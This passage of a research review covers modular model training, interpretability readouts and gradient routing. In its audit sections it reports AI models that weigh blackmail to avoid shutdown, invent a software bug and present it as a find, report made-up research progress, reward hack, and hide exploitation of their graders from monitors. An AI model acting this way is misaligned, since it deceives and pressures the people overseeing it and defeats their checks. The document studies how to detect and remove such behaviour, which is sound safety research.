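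| Joint training, same compute | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Training with a frozen partner was evidently important. Separate training compares well with joint training when both use equal compute. With the same data, joint training scored 3.7 points higher but needed about twice the compute. How much worse separate training performs therefore depends on whether data or compute is scarcer.

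A larger version had eight experts and 37 billion parameters. Removing its news expert lowered its news-writing score and had little effect on unrelated tasks. This is a weak test of independence, because the public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full version. Removing the maths expert would have been more informative, since the public model scored only 8.2 on maths, compared with 48.5 for the full version.

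### Experts modelled on brain networks

The boundaries between parts can also come from neuroscience. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of each layer in two models with about 1 billion parameters. The copies became experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, each modelled on a brain network.

The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to an expert. They then froze the experts and trained the router. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples.

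The experts were specialised. Removing the logic expert substantially lowered maths scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. But the other three experts couldn't work without the language expert. Removing it usually reduced performance on every test to the level of guessing. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the project page for the later published version, reports the same effects of removing the logic and social experts in a 3-billion-parameter model.

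To test whether the division helped, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained other versions in which each sentence went to a random expert in the first stage. The two brain-inspired versions averaged 38.7 and 36.3 across seven tests, compared with 37.6 and 33.6 for their random counterparts. Ordinary fine-tuning without experts gave 37.7 and 35.8, so the gain over a model with no modules was at most one point. The results suggest that a meaningful division works better than a random one, but they don't show that the brain's division is better than, for example, a division by school subject.

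*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) uses six experts instead of four. The choice of six is based on how finely brain-imaging studies can reliably separate regions, and each expert is paired with one region that its activity should match. A match would be evidence about what an expert represents, but not about whether the other experts depend on it.

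### Noise between a controller and its modules

A part is hard to reuse if another part does most of its work. In robotics, *MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem with a "boss" network that sends signals to worker modules, such as one for each leg. The workers should be reusable on a robot with more legs, but the boss might learn every detail of the movement and leave the workers only passing on its commands.

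They therefore added random noise η to the boss's signals while training the network to imitate an existing controller F:

minimise the average of (W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²

Here s is the state of the robot, B is the boss and W is a worker. This is approximately the imitation error plus a penalty on how much the noise changes the worker's output. Suppose a robot arm uses five motors to turn a lever. The worker can resist most of the noise by responding only to the part of the signal that specifies the lever's angle and working out the five motor commands itself.

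Tjandrasuwita and colleagues transferred modules from a six-legged robot to a twelve-legged one, so that training could focus on the new central controller. Across their experiments, the method trained at least as efficiently as two alternatives. Connection penalties discourage links between parts, whereas this method makes detailed instructions unreliable. But it still uses a central controller, and the designers chose the modules in advance from the robot's physical parts.

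### What keeps the parts separate afterwards?

Later training can erode the division of labour between parts, because it may change any part to improve any task. After the joint training in *Branch-Train-MiX*, the router often sent maths problems to the code expert and the original model's expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that specialisation "partially remains". The brain-inspired experts kept their roles better through training on the 939,000 examples, but that was much less training than the 80 billion tokens used in *Branch-Train-MiX*.

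Freezing the experts prevents them from drifting, and it may barely reduce performance. In a shorter test with 10 billion tokens of joint training, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found an average score of 34.7 with frozen experts and 34.6 with experts that continued to learn. Most of the useful learning at that stage seems to have been in the router and the attention layers.

A frozen expert is useless if the router stops sending it text. When Shen and colleagues added modules for a new language, they also froze the router's existing weights and penalised large values in the new ones. Otherwise the router could have sent familiar text to the new modules, and the model would have seemed to lose abilities that its old modules still had.

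Load balancing keeps experts in use, but not necessarily in their original roles. Without it, the router in *Branch-Train-MiX* relied heavily on the maths expert and almost never used the code expert. Adding a load-balancing penalty made the code expert the main one for both code and maths. The score on one coding test rose from 19.5% to 27.4%, while the score on GSM8K, a maths test, fell from 34.6% to 29.8%.

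Experts can also hold duplicate knowledge. Those in *Branch-Train-MiX* and FlexOlmo all start as copies of the same network, so they probably have a lot of knowledge in common. In Command A+, disabling up to 32 of the experts most shared across different kinds of text lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about 11 points, which suggests that other experts could do much of the same work. Duplication helps a part work alone, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to confine a capability to one part so that they can remove it.

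An expert that is always active could reduce duplication by storing what every subject needs. In EMO, with the pool size fixed at 32, adding such an expert raised the full model's MMLU score by 1.7 points but lowered the scores of the smaller parts by 0.4 to 0.9 points. After fine-tuning, the differences were mostly negligible.

Wang and colleagues also tried updating one part of EMO separately. They extracted 32 experts, fine-tuned them, and put them back. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the 32 experts alone. The router may still have sent some tokens to the other 96 experts, which hadn't been fine-tuned.

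## Does this organisation help people inspect or correct a model?

If a model passes intermediate conclusions through a shared channel, a developer may be able to read them there or change them by training. If one part contains a skill, deleting that part should remove the skill. Researchers have had some success with all three approaches, though much of the evidence comes from small models or individual transcripts.

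### Reading the channel

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. Each reading takes little compute because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Anthropic used the lens in safety audits.

In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal" as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown.

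The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. To test whether it behaved well partly because it recognised a test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for such words. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

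Nanda points out that removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test. Because what the model writes affects what it does next, the change in behaviour may come partly from the altered text.

Nanda was more impressed by a case involving Opus 4.5. The model searched for recent interpretability research, and an automated auditor returned invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. On the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation from reading the transcript.

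Another case comes from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. The model failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed plans, and "fake" appeared before the model's text contained any word related to deception.

### Models trained to misbehave

These cases don't show how often the lens misses something or raises a false alarm. Gurnee and colleagues ran more systematic tests on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

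One model had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The test applied the lens as the model began to reply to 40 ordinary coding requests. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" often appeared among the lens's top ten words, but almost never in a comparison model. Later safety training weakened this signal without removing it. The signal was already present when the model had only been trained on documents about reward hacking and had not yet practised it, so it may partly reflect the content of those documents.

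The other model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model's readout, or when the older logit lens was applied to the misbehaving model. Nanda considers this impressive because many researchers had taken a while to find the hidden objective. But he warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make hidden objectives easier to detect in these models than in ordinary ones.

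### What a reading is worth

Nanda thinks the lens is about as useful as sparse autoencoders and easier to use. Sparse autoencoders are an older tool that splits activations into many learned features. He recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, and suspects that using it to monitor for deception would produce many false positives.

An informal outside test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B partly supports both the lens's promise and this caution. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting when the model had silently followed a hint, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies, but this lead was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. The lens did not produce the false alarms the tester had expected on control inputs with no hidden behaviour.

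The need for tools for inspecting models is growing. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less about how it reached a decision.

But reading the channel can also miss some of what a model computes. Claude could keep track of a line's length without using the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could likewise become so practised that it bypasses the channel. So an alarming readout is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

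### Training what a model would say

Training a model to be an assistant already changes what its channel contains. In one example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain had gone. While the trained assistant was still processing the message, its readout contained "unsafe" and "dangerous". Before assistant training, the same model's readout contained "pain" and "feels".

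Gurnee and colleagues tried to use this link in a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and cut each transcript off at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku was given 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution when it wrote the answer, and the researchers removed these principles from the training example. In one transcript, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and it described this as deceptive in its answer.

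The training loss covered only the words of the reflection, so the model was never trained directly on better behaviour during the task. The evaluations did not include a prompt to reflect.

One evaluation gave the model 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress summary. The other used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers repeated both evaluations after removing lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active.

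| Evaluation | Original model | After reflection training | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the directions reversed nearly all of the improvement on the invented bugs. The result for hidden instructions is weaker than it looks, because the removal also made the original model more deceptive. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original before the removal and 0.25 lower after the directions were removed from both, so about three quarters of its advantage did not depend on them.

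The improvement is notable because, as Lindsey writes, alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Here the training examples came from agents' tasks, but the model also improved in short role-plays. Both evaluations measured honesty, though, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how far the method generalises. Nanda adds that many theories of how models work could have suggested the method, so its success is little evidence for a workspace in particular.

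Using the channel for training may also make it less reliable for monitoring. Once training has put "honest" into the readout, seeing the word there is weaker evidence that the model is being honest.

### Gradient routing

Deleting a part only removes a skill if the rest of the network hasn't learned it. Groups of experts chosen after ordinary training rarely meet this condition. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead decide in advance which part of a network may learn from which data. In its simplest form, the method changes each weight by

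Δθ_i = −η m_i(x) ∂L/∂θ_i

where L is the loss, η is the learning rate, and m_i(x) is 1 if weight i may learn from example x and 0 if it may not. The whole network still processes every example.

Suppose a network's knowledge of Spanish is u + v, where u is in the main network and v is in a part set aside for Spanish. Training pushes the sum from 0 towards 1. If Spanish text can change only v, then v becomes 1, u stays at 0, and deleting v removes the knowledge. Ordinary training would raise both u and v to 0.5, so deleting v would leave half of it.

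The example also shows why the method can tolerate missing labels. Suppose an unlabelled Spanish text arrives after v has reached 1. Both parts are allowed to learn from it, but the error is already zero, so u doesn't change. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In practice the error never reaches zero, so some knowledge can still leak into the main network.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled ones did, but it also worsened the model's performance on other stories.

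They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen part raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage was not selective at first. After brief training on web text and then on two biology examples, the increases were 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text. The remaining effect was selective but small, since an increase of 0.18 lowers the probability of the correct token by only about 17%.

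### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that does less damage. If text is labelled as belonging to the unwanted topic, it updates only the dedicated weights. The researchers switch off the dedicated weights for some of the other text, so the network learns to work without them. The remaining text, which may include unlabelled examples of the topic, trains all the weights as usual.

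In one test, researchers removed Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the main network received 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens during training. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage, a measure of leakage, was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

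A more realistic test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Each layer had one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP units set aside for biology. After these parts were deleted, the model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. It kept more knowledge of the other three subjects than that second model did. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5% less compute.

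Shilov and colleagues trained the masked model on biology again to check whether the knowledge was gone. It took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained with the stricter filtering. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning method took only 50, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The masked model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general, since its recovery eventually resembled that of a similarly weak filtered model.

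### Several removable parts

A developer might want to give a virologist one set of abilities and a security researcher another. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each set. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead trained single models with a small removable module for each of several subjects.

The researchers measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, the models scored 0.95 on the topics whose modules they kept and 0.94 on general stories. The score on one removed topic was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never seen it. Scores on removed topics don't fall to zero because a model learns much of what it needs to predict those topics from general text. The pattern held whichever topic's module the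 researchers kept, which makes it a form of double dissociation.

The method also gave results close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

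### Removing a behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reward hacking. A developer can penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. When the researchers penalised an 8-billion-parameter model this way, it stopped using the hack the monitor could detect and used a different one in about 26% of its attempts.

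Their alternative adds two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the set that will be deleted. The reward stays the same, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When neurons were added and deleted without routing the updates, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

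It is less clear why this also prevented hacks the monitor couldn't detect. Training may have put little pressure on the model to find other hacks once a detectable one earned full reward. That can't explain the result of a second experiment, because the 32-billion-parameter model used there learned from a fixed set of another model's solutions. After routing and deletion, it never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when told to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. But Ward and colleagues ran each method only once, and it isn't always desirable for a model to ignore instructions.

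Routing can also fail because the deleted neurons learned useful skills from honest attempts, or because the remaining neurons learned a kind of cheating unlike anything the monitor flagged.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting part of a model has much the same limit as reading the channel, because it affects only what goes through that part. A practised computation can bypass the J-space, and a second copy of knowledge can remain elsewhere after a module is deleted. Copies are likely when a model learns a subject before its module has specialised, or from text that doesn't look like the labelled examples.

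Removing an unwanted ability is harder when it shares knowledge with a wanted one. For example, much of the knowledge needed to misuse biology is ordinary biology. A developer has to either leave this shared knowledge in the main network, where it still supports the unwanted ability, or put it in the module and lose it when the module is deleted. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing will reduce this trade-off, but don't expect it to disappear.

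The degree of overlap may depend on training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six models trained with selective gradient masking for different shares of their training steps, from none to all. Masking made the representations of biology more separate from those of other subjects, and the paper links greater entanglement to more collateral damage from unlearning. Training for separation could therefore make a model easier to correct later, even if the developer never deletes the dedicated part.
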